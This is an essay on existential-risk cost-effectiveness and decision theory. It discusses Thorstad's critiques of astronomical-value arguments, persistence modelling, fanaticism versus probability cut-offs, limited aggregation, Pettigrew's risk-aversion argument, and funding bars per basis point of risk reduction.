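The calculation assumes a constant risk, though, and when Thorstad published the argument as a blog post, a reader named Dan Keys showed how much depends on that assumption. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it survives, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion. To raise the chance of surviving the whole billion years by 10⁻⁸, a plan only has to raise the first figure from 1% to 1.01%, which is a small change and entirely in the near future.

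Thorstad replied that anyone who believes in such a future is making a strong claim about later risk and must argue for it, not just assign it a probability. Keys is right that no single plan needs to push the risk down to two in a million per century. But the risk must get that low somehow for the future to hold 10¹⁶ lives, and a funder who multiplies a reduction by that number is assuming that it will.

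### The value of one safer century

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, works out what a reduction in existential risk is worth if the risk doesn't fall over time. He uses a model by the philosopher Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which each century that humanity completes is worth v, each century carries the same risk r, and extinction ends all value.

1. Call the expected value of the future V. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, and if it does, it gains v and faces the same prospect again. So V = (1 − r)(v + V).
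2. Solving this gives V = v(1 − r)/r. Surviving the current century is therefore worth v + V, which is v/r.
3. A plan that removes a fraction f of this century's risk, and leaves later centuries alone, raises the chance of surviving this century by fr.
4. The plan's value is fr × v/r = fv.

The plan's value doesn't depend on how high the risk is to begin with. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the plan removes more of it, but the future that the plan saves is shorter, and the two effects balance exactly. Even a plan that eliminated this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century of human existence.

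For an absolute reduction a, the value is av/r, so a reduction of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. In Bostrom's example, a billion people live for a hundred years each, so v is a billion lives. If the risk is 20% every century and a plan reduces this century's risk by 10⁻⁸, the gain is 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹/0.2, which is 50 lives instead of Bostrom's hundred million.

This is awkward for people who argue that existential risk deserves enormous resources because it is so high. On the Practical Ethics blog, Thorstad argued that a high estimate of risk at best makes no difference to the case for astronomical value and often weakens it severely. But the formula leaves out cost. If nobody has worked on a 20% risk, removing a tenth of it may be much cheaper than removing a tenth of a 0.2% risk that governments have fought for decades, in which case the higher risk is still the better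 one to work on.

Thorstad tries several more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the hundredth century from now is worth a hundred times this one, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth 4.5v. These values are still modest, and growth adds much more if the risk is low. At 0.2% per century, the same relative reduction is worth 50v with linear growth and about 50,000v with quadratic growth.

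A longer-lasting reduction doesn't help much either. Eliminating the risk for N centuries is worth Nv. Cutting a 20% risk to 18% in every future century is worth five ninths of v, because a risk of 18% per century still ends humanity quite soon.

### Paying for safety from one danger among many

A plan usually addresses one danger. The risk it leaves untouched is called the background risk, and Thorstad's second criticism is that well-known estimates ignore it. His example is a 2017 calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which spending $250 billion on biosecurity removes 1% of the existential risk from biology.

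"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" computes the cost of saving one year of human life as C/(N × L × R). C is the cost of 250 billion dollars, N is the expected number of biological catastrophes per century, L is the number of life-years that a catastrophe would destroy, and R is the 1% relative reduction in risk. The paper sets L at 10¹⁶, which is ten billion people living for a million years. It estimates N by three methods, and the highest estimate is more than ten thousand times the lowest.

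Setting L at 10¹⁶ assumes that humanity will certainly last a million years if no biological catastrophe happens. Thorstad keeps the other inputs but assumes that humanity faces a total risk r in every century, of which b is biological. A permanent 1% cut in biological risk then adds 10¹² × 0.01b/[r(r − 0.01b)] life-years, where 10¹² is the life-years in one century. If the cut lasts only one century, it adds 10¹² × 0.01b/r.

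| Cost per life-year in dollars | Original estimate | Permanent cut, total risk 20% per century | One-century cut, total risk 20% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (N from 0.005 to 0.02) | 0.125–5 | 50–200 | 250–1,000 |
| Model 2 (N from 0.0000016 to 0.00008) | 31–1,600 | 12,500–625,000 | 60,000–3.1 million |
| Model 3 (N from 0.00005 to 0.00014) | 18–50 | 7,100–20,000 | 35,000–100,000 |

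The $5 in the top row seems to be a misprint, either made in Thorstad's table or copied into it, since the stated inputs give $0.50. The lowest cost estimate rises from $0.125 to $250, a factor of 2,000. Background risk accounts for a factor of 400, and limiting the risk reduction to one century accounts for the remaining factor of 5.

Whether the spending is still worthwhile depends on what it is compared with. Governments often value a life-year at tens of thousands of dollars, and everything in Model 1 easily meets that standard. Thorstad prefers to compare the spending with the best global health charities, which he puts at about 100 dollars per life-year. The one-century cut fails that comparison in all three models.

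These figures depend heavily on the 20% total risk. At a total risk of 1% per century, the permanent cut costs 25 to 50 cents per life-year in Model 1, close to the original estimate. So two people can agree on a biosecurity programme's price and its effect on biological risk, but still differ by a factor of hundreds about its value because they disagree about other dangers. Someone who sees only the programme's own numbers won't notice this disagreement.

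### How many people there will be

The third criticism is that Bostrom and others assume a planet or galaxy will hold about as many people as it could support. Thorstad points out that demographers, who estimate how many people there are likely to be, get far lower numbers. The global fertility rate has fallen from over 5 children per woman in 1965 to around 2.3, and in most developed countries it has for decades been too low to keep the population stable.

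He cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion future lives instead of 10¹⁶, Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth 300 lives.

Thorstad doubts that religious groups with large families will gradually replace everyone else, or that technology will increase birth rates by making children much easier to raise. Fertility is falling quickly in the highest-fertility groups too, and children often don't copy their parents' family size. Washing machines, disposable nappies and far shorter working hours have already made raising children easier, and people responded by having fewer.

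I wouldn't put much weight on any forecast of fertility rates thousands of years from now, and Thorstad asks readers to apply their own uncertainty. But population matters even if people settle space. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and compared spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on global health. Preventing extinction does more good in expectation if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad changes one assumption, so that settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before they move on, and the threshold drops to about 0.15%.

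### If the danger is temporary

The most important reply is that the risk may be high now and low later. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase "time of perils" for a period in which a civilisation invents technologies that can destroy it, and either learns to control them or dies. If humanity only needs to survive a short dangerous period to reach a long safe one, the value of surviving the dangerous period is no longer v/r.

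Let the dangerous period last N centuries at risk r, and let Vsafe be the value of the future that follows. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × Vsafe

The first term covers the dangerous period and can't exceed v. In the second, fr is the added chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries. Thorstad calculates the total for a plan that removes a tenth of this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

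| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

A small reduction in existential risk therefore has a large value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterward is extremely low. The researcher Carl Shulman has guessed that the long-run risk is one in a million per century. If he is right and two dangerous centuries come first, Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth about 8 million lives, compared with 50 if the risk stays at 20% per century.

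Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false, and goes through several reasons that people have given for it:

- Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds no account of how wisdom would cut the risk by a factor of thousands. Even if a country with 5% of the world's people began to care about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction.
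- Leopold Aschenbrenner has an economic model in which richer societies care less about extra consumption and spend more on safety, until the risk falls toward zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about extinction blame technology. It also assumes that societies spend optimally, and countries have every incentive to leave a global problem to each other.
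- Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes. Ord puts all natural risk this century at one in ten thousand and the total at one in six, so removing it would hardly matter. An engineered plague that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars as well.

Thorstad takes the economic argument most seriously, and he's right that it needs more support than its author has given it. However, he sets aside, for lack of space, the argument that advanced AI might put civilisation under the control of something able to manage every other risk. Defenders of the hypothesis now rely on that argument more than on most others, so his case against the hypothesis is incomplete.

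### Replies to Thorstad

In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether any leading organisation or researcher had answered Thorstad. People in the discussion linked to forum comments by Shulman and an article by Tarsney that predates the criticisms, but nobody cited a peer-reviewed reply. The economist Philip Trammell wrote that earlier work had refuted every important argument Thorstad makes. His detailed example concerned a different paper, about how often long-term effects should decide what we do, so it doesn't settle anything about background risk or population.

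In the fullest direct reply, a blog post titled *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that we shouldn't reason from an average risk per century when there is some chance that the risk will fall almost to zero. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it if a plan prevented one catastrophe. Together these divide the value of preventing the catastrophe by 100. A 1% chance that people will try to fill the universe with happy lives divides it by another 100. Bostrom's largest estimate is 10⁵² lives, so dividing by 10,000 still leaves 10⁴⁸ in expectation.

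This argument is correct within its limits, and it shows that a constant risk of 20% doesn't refute Bostrom. To get the low value, you have to be nearly certain that the risk will never become very small, and I don't see what would justify that certainty.

But Thorstad has an answer in a podcast interview, which a participant in the Mathers discussion transcribed. He calls his approach "shedding zeros". Whenever he presents one criticism, somebody says their argument would still hold after losing a few orders of magnitude, and for that criticism alone they are usually right. But people say this about every criticism, and the losses multiply. An audience member might concede eight zeros on population alone, which would reduce Bostrom's hundred million lives to one.

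Whether small probabilities can cancel out the large number of future lives depends on the starting estimate. With 10¹⁶ lives, they can do so quickly. With 10⁵², they hardly can, but then almost all of the value comes from outcomes that are very unlikely and unimaginably large. Tarsney similarly concludes that the case rests either on plausible but unproven claims about the world or on a willingness to act on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs.

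A commenter on the blogger's reply noticed another drawback of the repaired argument. The original assumed dangerous technology and a large future, and the repaired version also assumes that some technology can remove nearly all other risk and that a civilisation will use it well. Anyone who doubts these extra assumptions has less reason to support the work, and a funder who relies on them should list them beside the target.

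### How long a reduction lasts

The research organisation Rethink Priorities uses the term "persistence" for how long a plan's effect on risk lasts. A law that parliament repeals after five years has a persistence of five years, while a space shield that deflects asteroids might work for thousands of years. A Rethink Priorities report by Arvo Muñoz Morán extends the Ord model from centuries to years and compares 20 combinations of future risk and future value.

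One example assumes a universe that lasts 10,000 years, with a risk of about 0.22% per year for the first century (20% in total) and 0.01% per year after that. Halving the risk for five years is worth about 28.6 years of the world at its present value. Nearly all of that benefit comes long after the five years end, from people who are alive because humanity survived.

Persistence can raise a plan's value by a factor of up to 30 in the simplest case, but with diminishing returns. Extending a plan's effect from one year to two adds much more value than extending it from 100 years to 101, because humanity is less likely to be around for the later year. Rethink Priorities suspects that few plans last more than 50 years. Politics and technology change, and somebody else would probably have done something similar eventually.

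The report also replaces the single time of perils with a series of "great filters", which are dangerous periods separated by safer ones. AI might be the first, and unfriendly aliens or the death of the Sun might come later. This seems more plausible than assuming that humanity has exactly one dangerous period and is living in it now. With the report's default settings, a second filter lowers the value of a reduction by only about 25%. The assumption about growth matters far more. During a time of perils, a reduction is worth 11 million times as much if value grows with the cube of time as if it stays constant.

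With persistence held fixed, the highest value among the 20 scenarios is about a hundred million times the lowest. The report likens this to the difference between the length of a pencil and the distance from London to Sydney. A funder who reads only one of the 20 results will therefore see a value that depends mostly on the modeller's assumptions.

A "basis point" of risk reduction can be relative or absolute. Rethink Priorities describes reducing risk by "one basis point", but in its model this means reducing the existing risk by 0.01% of its value. If the risk is 20%, that is a reduction of 0.002 percentage points, or a fifth of a basis point in the usual absolute sense.

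A reader of the report objected that the later risk in its model never falls below one in 10,000 per year. At that level, humanity's chance of surviving another million years is about 10⁻⁴³, so the model practically rules out a long future. The reader suggested treating the risk as constant but unknown. If every level from 0 to 100% per century is equally likely at first, then each century that humanity survives is evidence that the level is low, and the chance of surviving n centuries is 1/(n + 1).

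Here the risk this century is 50%, worse than almost any forecast, but the chance of surviving ten million centuries, or a billion years, is one in ten million, ten times what Bostrom's reduction requires. A high risk today is therefore compatible with some chance of a very long future. But the expected number of those centuries that we survive, which is the sum of the chances of reaching each one, is only about 16, so a small chance of lasting a billion years doesn't by itself make the expected future long.

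### What the target must state

The period needs an end date, and the target must give the cumulative risk up to that date. A claim such as "cuts annual risk by 9%" is too vague to judge. Suppose the risk is 0.223% per year, or 20% over a century, and a plan lowers it to 0.203% per year. The plan removes about 16 basis points from the century's risk if the effect lasts ten years, and about 160 if it lasts all hundred. Whoever proposes the plan should say when the effect begins, how long it lasts and whether it fades.

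The baseline has to cover the same years as the target. If another government would have passed the same law in 2040, a plan that passes it in 2030 gets credit for only ten years of lower risk, however long the law stays in force. The baseline should also give the total risk from all causes and, separately, the part the plan addresses, because the plan's value depends strongly on the risks it doesn't address. The target should specify whether the risk is expected to stay level or fall after the end date, and why.

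None of this identifies a plan that only postpones disaster. Vasco Grilo, another participant in the Mathers discussion, suspects that most reductions are like this, since delaying an extinction from 2025 to 2026 is much easier than preventing it until humanity has settled the stars. A simple check is to also estimate the chance of survival to a later date. If the plan that removes 16 basis points of risk by 2100 leaves later risk unchanged, and the next century also carries a 20% risk, the plan should still raise the chance of surviving to 2200 by about 13 basis points. If the estimated gain for 2200 is close to zero, the plan has only delayed the disaster, which may be worth funding but doesn't make humanity safe.

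## Deciding whether very small probabilities count

A plan with a clear measure and period can still be almost certain to achieve nothing. Suppose the existential risk this century is 10%, and a plan lowers it by one in a million. The risk is too large to dismiss, but the plan has only a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference between catastrophe and survival. Or suppose a physics experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. A ban would certainly stop the experiment, but the Earth would almost certainly have survived without the ban.

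People dismiss both plans by saying that the probability is too small to bother with. For the experiment, they mean the probability of the catastrophe, but for the 10% risk, they mean the probability that the plan makes a difference. The two probabilities need separate rules, because a rule for ignoring improbable catastrophes doesn't apply to a risk of 10%.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, compares two kinds of choice that show the difference. With a probability of one in a million plugged in, they look like this:

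- You can save one person for certain, or take a two-in-a-million chance of saving a million people.
- A million people have a 49.9999% chance of surviving. You can save one other person for certain, or raise the million's chance to 50.0001%.

In both choices, the long shot saves two people in expectation. Tarsney thinks that anyone who finds it absurd to prefer the long shot in one choice will also find it absurd in the other. But when a million people already have an even chance of survival, no outcome is improbable, and the long shot just changes the probabilities slightly. He argues that work on existential risk is nearly always like this. Voting is similar, since your candidate usually has a decent chance whether or not you vote.

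### The case for counting every chance

Under expected value theory, halving the chance of a benefit halves the value of that chance, however small it gets. Philosophers call an extreme consequence of this fanaticism, the view that for any sure benefit, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, a gamble with that probability of winning is better than the sure benefit if its finite prize is big enough.

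*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor with 2,000 dollars who can fund either bed nets, which would certainly save one person from malaria, or speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. Its expected value is higher than that of the bed nets even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and would still be higher if the bed nets saved a billion people.

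Wilkinson himself finds this counterintuitive, but he doesn't trust that intuition. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. Many people also thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If people treat a 1% risk as zero, their intuitions about one-in-a-million chances aren't much of a guide.

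Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that it may be silly to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that a nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore the same chance of killing a million people. He also argued that no one should ignore a small risk that people will take a great many times. You can accept both points and still give your 2,000 dollars to the malaria charity, because the engineer's case involves one expected death and no astronomical numbers.

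### The case for a cut-off

The idea of ignoring very small probabilities goes back at least to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) defended versions of it.

Smith argues that people have limited time and can't calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so any sensible rule must tolerate small errors. Everyone agrees that we may ignore an outcome with a probability of zero, so a rule that tolerates small errors must also let us ignore an outcome whose probability is very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that a rule for ignoring tiny probabilities must tolerate small errors too. If we may ignore anything below one in a million, we may also ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything.

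Monton argues that we only live once. Maximising expected value works out well on average for someone who faces the same gamble over and over, but nobody lives long enough to average out gambles with one-in-a-billion odds. Wilkinson grants that this is partly persuasive when people choose for themselves. But how well the world goes depends on the choices of very many people, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed.

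Whether an outcome falls below a cut-off also depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give the example of a 50% chance of ten more happy years. If "ten happy years" counts as one outcome, its probability is well above the cut-off. But those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off, and someone who ignored each of them would value the offer at nothing.

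Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting. You rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore those at both extremes, except to break ties. This solves the problem of description, but it leaves an abrupt change at the cut-off. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the cut-off is no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it.

A cut-off is attractive mainly because it protects people from "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. But according to a forum summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for giving priority to the far future. Under tail discounting, for example, if extinction has a probability of 10% and survival 90%,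 neither is in the tails, so a fall in extinction risk from 10% to 9.9999% counts in full.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the general problem with a story. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

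| Trades accepted | Happy years on offer | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade looks favorable, but someone who accepts them all gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that each of the three possible responses has a drawback.

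**Refusing a trade** is called timidity. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, you stop at trade 11,508, where you would not give up another tenth of a percent of your chance for any number of extra years.

This is harder to defend than it sounds. Imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Suppose it is changed so that a win usually saves 10,000 people, but one win in a hundred saves only 999. The new raffle is plainly better. The next change raises the usual prize to 100,000 and lowers the unlucky one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, an unlucky win saves nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people. If each change is an improvement, the final raffle must be better than the original. A timid person has to deny this conclusion in at least one case of this kind.

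Timidity can also make a choice depend on things the choice doesn't affect. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism may need to know how well life went in ancient Egypt to decide which of two options is better today.

**Accepting every trade** is what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism. The St Petersburg gamble is a problem for this view. It pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so it is better than any prize it can pay, and you would swap whatever you won for another go.

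A reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite benefit. A funder who accepted this might have to give up reducing existential risk and instead fund whichever project had the best chance of producing an infinite payoff, such as eternal bliss.

One option is to deny that "better than" carries through the series, so that the last ticket isn't better than the first even though each ticket is better than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave this option aside. A funder who accepts it may compare plans in pairs and never find a best one.

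All of these are hard to accept, and the paper doesn't choose between them. But a funder can judge most plans without choosing one. The paradox is a good reason to distrust any calculation that depends on the bottom rows of the table, but not to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of saving the eight billion people alive today, which is worth 8,000 lives in expectation.

### Ten thousand long shots

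Suppose that 10,000 independent plans each have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them works is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or almost exactly 1%. A funder who ignores any chance below one in 100,000 will reject all 10,000 plans and give up about a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe, worth some 80 million present lives in expectation. The same funder would seriously consider the plans if somebody submitted them as a single programme.

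The natural fix is to apply the cut-off to the whole effort, and Wilkinson suggests something similar in replying to Monton. The 10,000 plans would then count, but someone has to decide which plans belong to the effort. Ten plans that each have a one-in-a-million chance of success together fall just short of a cut-off of one in 100,000, and adding an eleventh puts the whole group above it. It would be strange for a plan to become worth funding because a stranger had started a similar one. A worthless plan could also pass the cut-off if it were grouped with enough others. To exclude it, the funder must ask how much each plan adds to the group's chance of success, which means counting very small probabilities after all.

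The repair also assumes that the plans are independent. If all 10,000 rely on the same theory of physics, and that theory has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, they all fail if it is false, so the chance that any of them succeeds is still at most one in a million. The main benefit of judging the whole effort is that it makes the funder ask what the plans have in common.

Some funders will prefer to keep judging plans one at a time and ignoring small changes. Tarsney shows that this rule can lead to circular preferences. For example, someone might always prefer a sure gain of one life to avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of any loss, and start with a guarantee of saving 1,000,001 people.

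1. A lottery has a million equally likely tickets. The first trade saves one more person whichever ticket comes up, but 1,000,001 fewer if it is ticket number one.
2. The second trade does the same with ticket number two, and so on through all million tickets. Our trader accepts every time.
3. By the end, the result for every ticket has gone up by a million people and down by 1,000,001.

After a million trades that each looked like an improvement, the trader is guaranteed to save 1,000,000 people, one fewer than at the start.

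Tarsney concludes that we should reject general rules of this kind, though he admits that the circle of trades is very long. Someone who ignored only changes below 10⁻¹⁵ would have to make at least 10¹⁵ trades to complete it, so a swindler would struggle to exploit them. He doesn't think everyone must be a fanatic either, and favours a middle position that allows people to have no settled preference between a sure gain and a long shot. That seems reasonable as philosophy, but a funder with a deadline still has to choose between the two.

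### Many tiny claims against one large one

Everything so far assumes that benefits to different people add up. On a view called limited aggregation, small claims can outweigh a large one only if each is big enough to be relevant to it. For example, no number of headaches outweighs a death, but enough people losing their legs might. Thorstad cites 2022 papers by Emma Curran and Karri Heikkinen as challenges to the aggregation assumptions behind the case for reducing existential risk.

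A plan that lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ would, in expectation, save 80 of the eight billion people alive. But each person's chance of dying falls by only one in 100 million, which is worth about 13 seconds of expected life to someone with 40 years left. Suppose the same money could save one person who would otherwise die. If we judge the claims before anyone knows the outcome, we weigh eight billion claims to 13 seconds each against one claim to 40 years. A believer in limited aggregation may well save the one person.

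The result is different if we judge claims by what actually happens. The plan will almost certainly make no difference, and then nobody has a claim to it. But with a probability of 10⁻⁸ it saves eight billion people, each of whom has a claim as large as the single person's, because a whole life is at stake. So we again have to decide how much weight to give an improbable outcome.

Extinction is unusual in this respect. Imagine a pollutant that gives each of the eight billion an independent one-in-100-million chance of dying. Beforehand, each person's claim is again worth 13 seconds. But the pollutant will almost certainly kill about 80 people, although nobody can say in advance who they will be. Someone who judges claims by what happens can treat cleaning up the pollutant as saving about 80 lives, but can't say the same of the extinction plan.

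Repeated choices are a serious problem for limited aggregation, at least when people judge the claims beforehand. Tarsney mentions Parfit's argument about a choice between an extra year of life for one person and an extra minute for everybody. In a population of a million, choosing the year a million times, once for each person, gives everyone an extra year. Choosing the minute every time gives everyone a million extra minutes, which is nearly two years.

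The same happens with extinction. Ten million plans that each remove a 10⁻⁸ risk of extinction would together eliminate a 10% risk. If the money for each plan were used to save one person instead, ten million people would be saved, or one in 800 of those alive. Given those odds, nearly everyone would rather have the 10% risk removed than a one-in-800 chance of being rescued. This counts heavily against using limited aggregation to reject plans one by one when the total effort is large, but much less against using it to reject an isolated plan that nobody will ever repeat.

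### Risk aversion

People who dislike long shots often call themselves risk-averse. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory of risk aversion that departs from expected utility. In her theory, you rank the outcomes from worst to best and give the bad ones more weight than their probabilities. An outcome's weight is R(the probability of doing at least that well) − R(the probability of doing better). A common choice is R(p) = pᵏ, where k is above 1 for someone who is risk-averse.

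With k = 1.5, a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird is worth about as much as seeing 35 for certain. A birdwatcher with this attitude to risk will choose a reserve where she is sure to see 49 over one that offers the 50% chance of 100.

This doesn't give a cut-off. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, the weight of an improbable prize is never zero, so a big enough prize will always make up for its low probability. Risk aversion also doesn't necessarily count against tiny reductions in existential risk. If extinction is the worst possible outcome and has a probability of 10%, someone with k = 1.5 gives a small reduction in that probability about 1.4 times as much weight as a risk-neutral person does.

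The result can reverse if some futures are worse than extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) models four outcomes and measures their value in years of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure.

| Outcome | Value | Probability | Weight with k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy future | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
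| Mediocre future | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long miserable future | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donation lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the probabilities of the other three outcomes in proportion. This adds about a billion of these excellent years in expectation. But a person with k = 1.5 gives the miserable future nearly five times the weight of the happy one, even though the miserable future is a hundred times less likely. For that person, the donation makes things worse, and the best option is a charity that works towards a painless end for humanity.

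Pettigrew argues that even people who aren't risk-averse may have to agree. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Three would rather turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because anyone whose choices could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the cautious. Since most people are risk-averse, he concludes that a donor choosing for humanity should be cautious too.

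He doesn't ask anyone to act on this. He expects many readers to conclude that one of the premises is wrong, and says he doesn't know which conclusion to draw. He also answers several objections:

- Perhaps art and science make the happy future better than pleasure alone would. Tripling its value is enough to reverse the result at k = 1.5, but at k = 1.6 the result survives even if the value is eight times as high.
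- Perhaps extinction is more likely than 1%. He finds that this doesn't change the ranking at any level of extinction risk.
- Perhaps the donation would also improve the futures in which humanity survives. This soon reverses the result at k = 1.5, but much more risk-averse people would need a far larger improvement.
- The theory can override a preference that everyone affected shares. Pettigrew replies that any plausible theory that adds up people's welfare can do the same when they have different attitudes to risk.

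The argument's weakest point is its numbers. At k = 1.5, the ranking reverses if the miserable future is ten times less likely than Pettigrew assumes, and nobody can estimate the chance of a billion years of misery to within a factor of ten. The ranking also reverses if both long futures are a hundred times more likely, which would still give the happy one a probability of only 0.1%. Still, risk-averse people have a good reason to ask whether a plan makes terrible futures more likely along with good ones.

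### What each view implies for a minimum

For someone who weighs outcomes in proportion to their probability, no reduction is too small to count. A reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth 80 present lives, before counting any future ones, and whether it is worth funding depends on its cost.

A cut-off for improbable outcomes applies to the probability of the catastrophe, not to the size of the reduction. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would still count reducing a 10% risk by a thousandth of a basis point, but not banning an experiment with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. The cut-off may also lower the plan's estimated benefit. If that person thinks humanity has a one-in-ten-million chance of lasting a billion years, they can't include the whole billion years in the plan's value.

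A cut-off for the difference a plan makes does set a minimum reduction in risk. If the cut-off is one in 100,000, the minimum is a tenth of a basis point. Anyone who uses this rule has to say whether it applies to a single grant or a whole field, and has to accept Tarsney's circle.

Under limited aggregation, the smallest risk reduction that counts depends on the competing claims. If a claim must be at least a thousandth as large as a death to compete with it, and we judge claims before outcomes are known, the plan must lower each person's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points (ten basis points), regardless of population size. Risk aversion sets no minimum size, but it can rule out a plan of any size if it makes futures worse than extinction more likely.

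A funder who wants a probability cut-off should apply it to the catastrophe and to the whole line of work. At that level, it can exclude far-fetched dangers and theories without discarding thousands of useful plans. If a line of work passes, the funder should judge each plan within it by how much risk reduction it adds for its cost.

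## Setting the smallest reduction worth its cost

A target that requires every plan to remove at least one basis point of risk will exclude some very cheap plans and admit some extremely expensive ones. Suppose one plan costs $1,000 and removes 10⁻⁸ of risk, the millionth of a percentage point in Bostrom's example. Another costs $100 billion and removes two basis points. Only the second meets the minimum, although it costs $50 billion per basis point, compared with $10 million for the first.

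A minimum works better as a price. A funding bar is the highest price per basis point that a funder will pay, and it gives the smallest worthwhile reduction for a plan of any size:

smallest worthwhile reduction = cost of the plan ÷ funding bar

At a bar of $100 million per basis point, a $1,000 plan has to reduce risk by only 10⁻⁹. A $1 million plan has to reduce it by 10⁻⁶, and a $1 billion plan has to reduce it by 10⁻³, or a tenth of a percentage point.

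The cost has to include the time people spend finding, checking and supervising the plan. At the same bar, Bostrom's reduction is worth $10,000, and an expert's time just to check whether the claim is true could easily cost that much. Plans for very small reductions will often fail for this reason, even if the work itself costs almost nothing.

Some very small reductions should still count as worth their cost. In 2021, the researcher Linch Zhang asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum what they would pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point. In Zhang's example, the risk from asteroids this century is one in a million, and somebody can remove a tenth of it for $100,000, which works out to $100 million per basis point. Zhang called this a pretty good deal, as long as the estimate was robust, the plan needed little oversight and the possible harms were negligible.

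### Three questions about price

Published prices for a basis point of risk reduction range from under $2 million to over $70 billion. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) suspects that much of the confusion comes from people answering three different questions. He wrote the piece for the charity evaluator SoGive several years before publishing it.

- **What is survival worth?** He values a year of life at $50,000 to $100,000 or more. If the eight billion people alive today have 40 years left on average, a basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation and is worth $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion. A government needs a figure like this to weigh safety against everything else its citizens could buy.
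- **What price would match global health spending?** The best global health charities can save a life for about $5,000, so 800,000 lives would cost $4 billion. A donor needs this figure to choose between malaria nets and existential risk.
- **What do the best available plans cost?** A funder who has already decided to spend a fixed budget on existential risk needs to know how cheaply that budget can buy a reduction.

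Counting future lives greatly raises both what a reduction is worth and the price at which it matches global health. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, a basis point saves 10¹² of them, and the price that matches global health is $5,000 trillion, or about fifty years of the world's economic output. But counting those lives doesn't make any plan cheaper or give the funder more money, so the bar for choosing between plans doesn't change.

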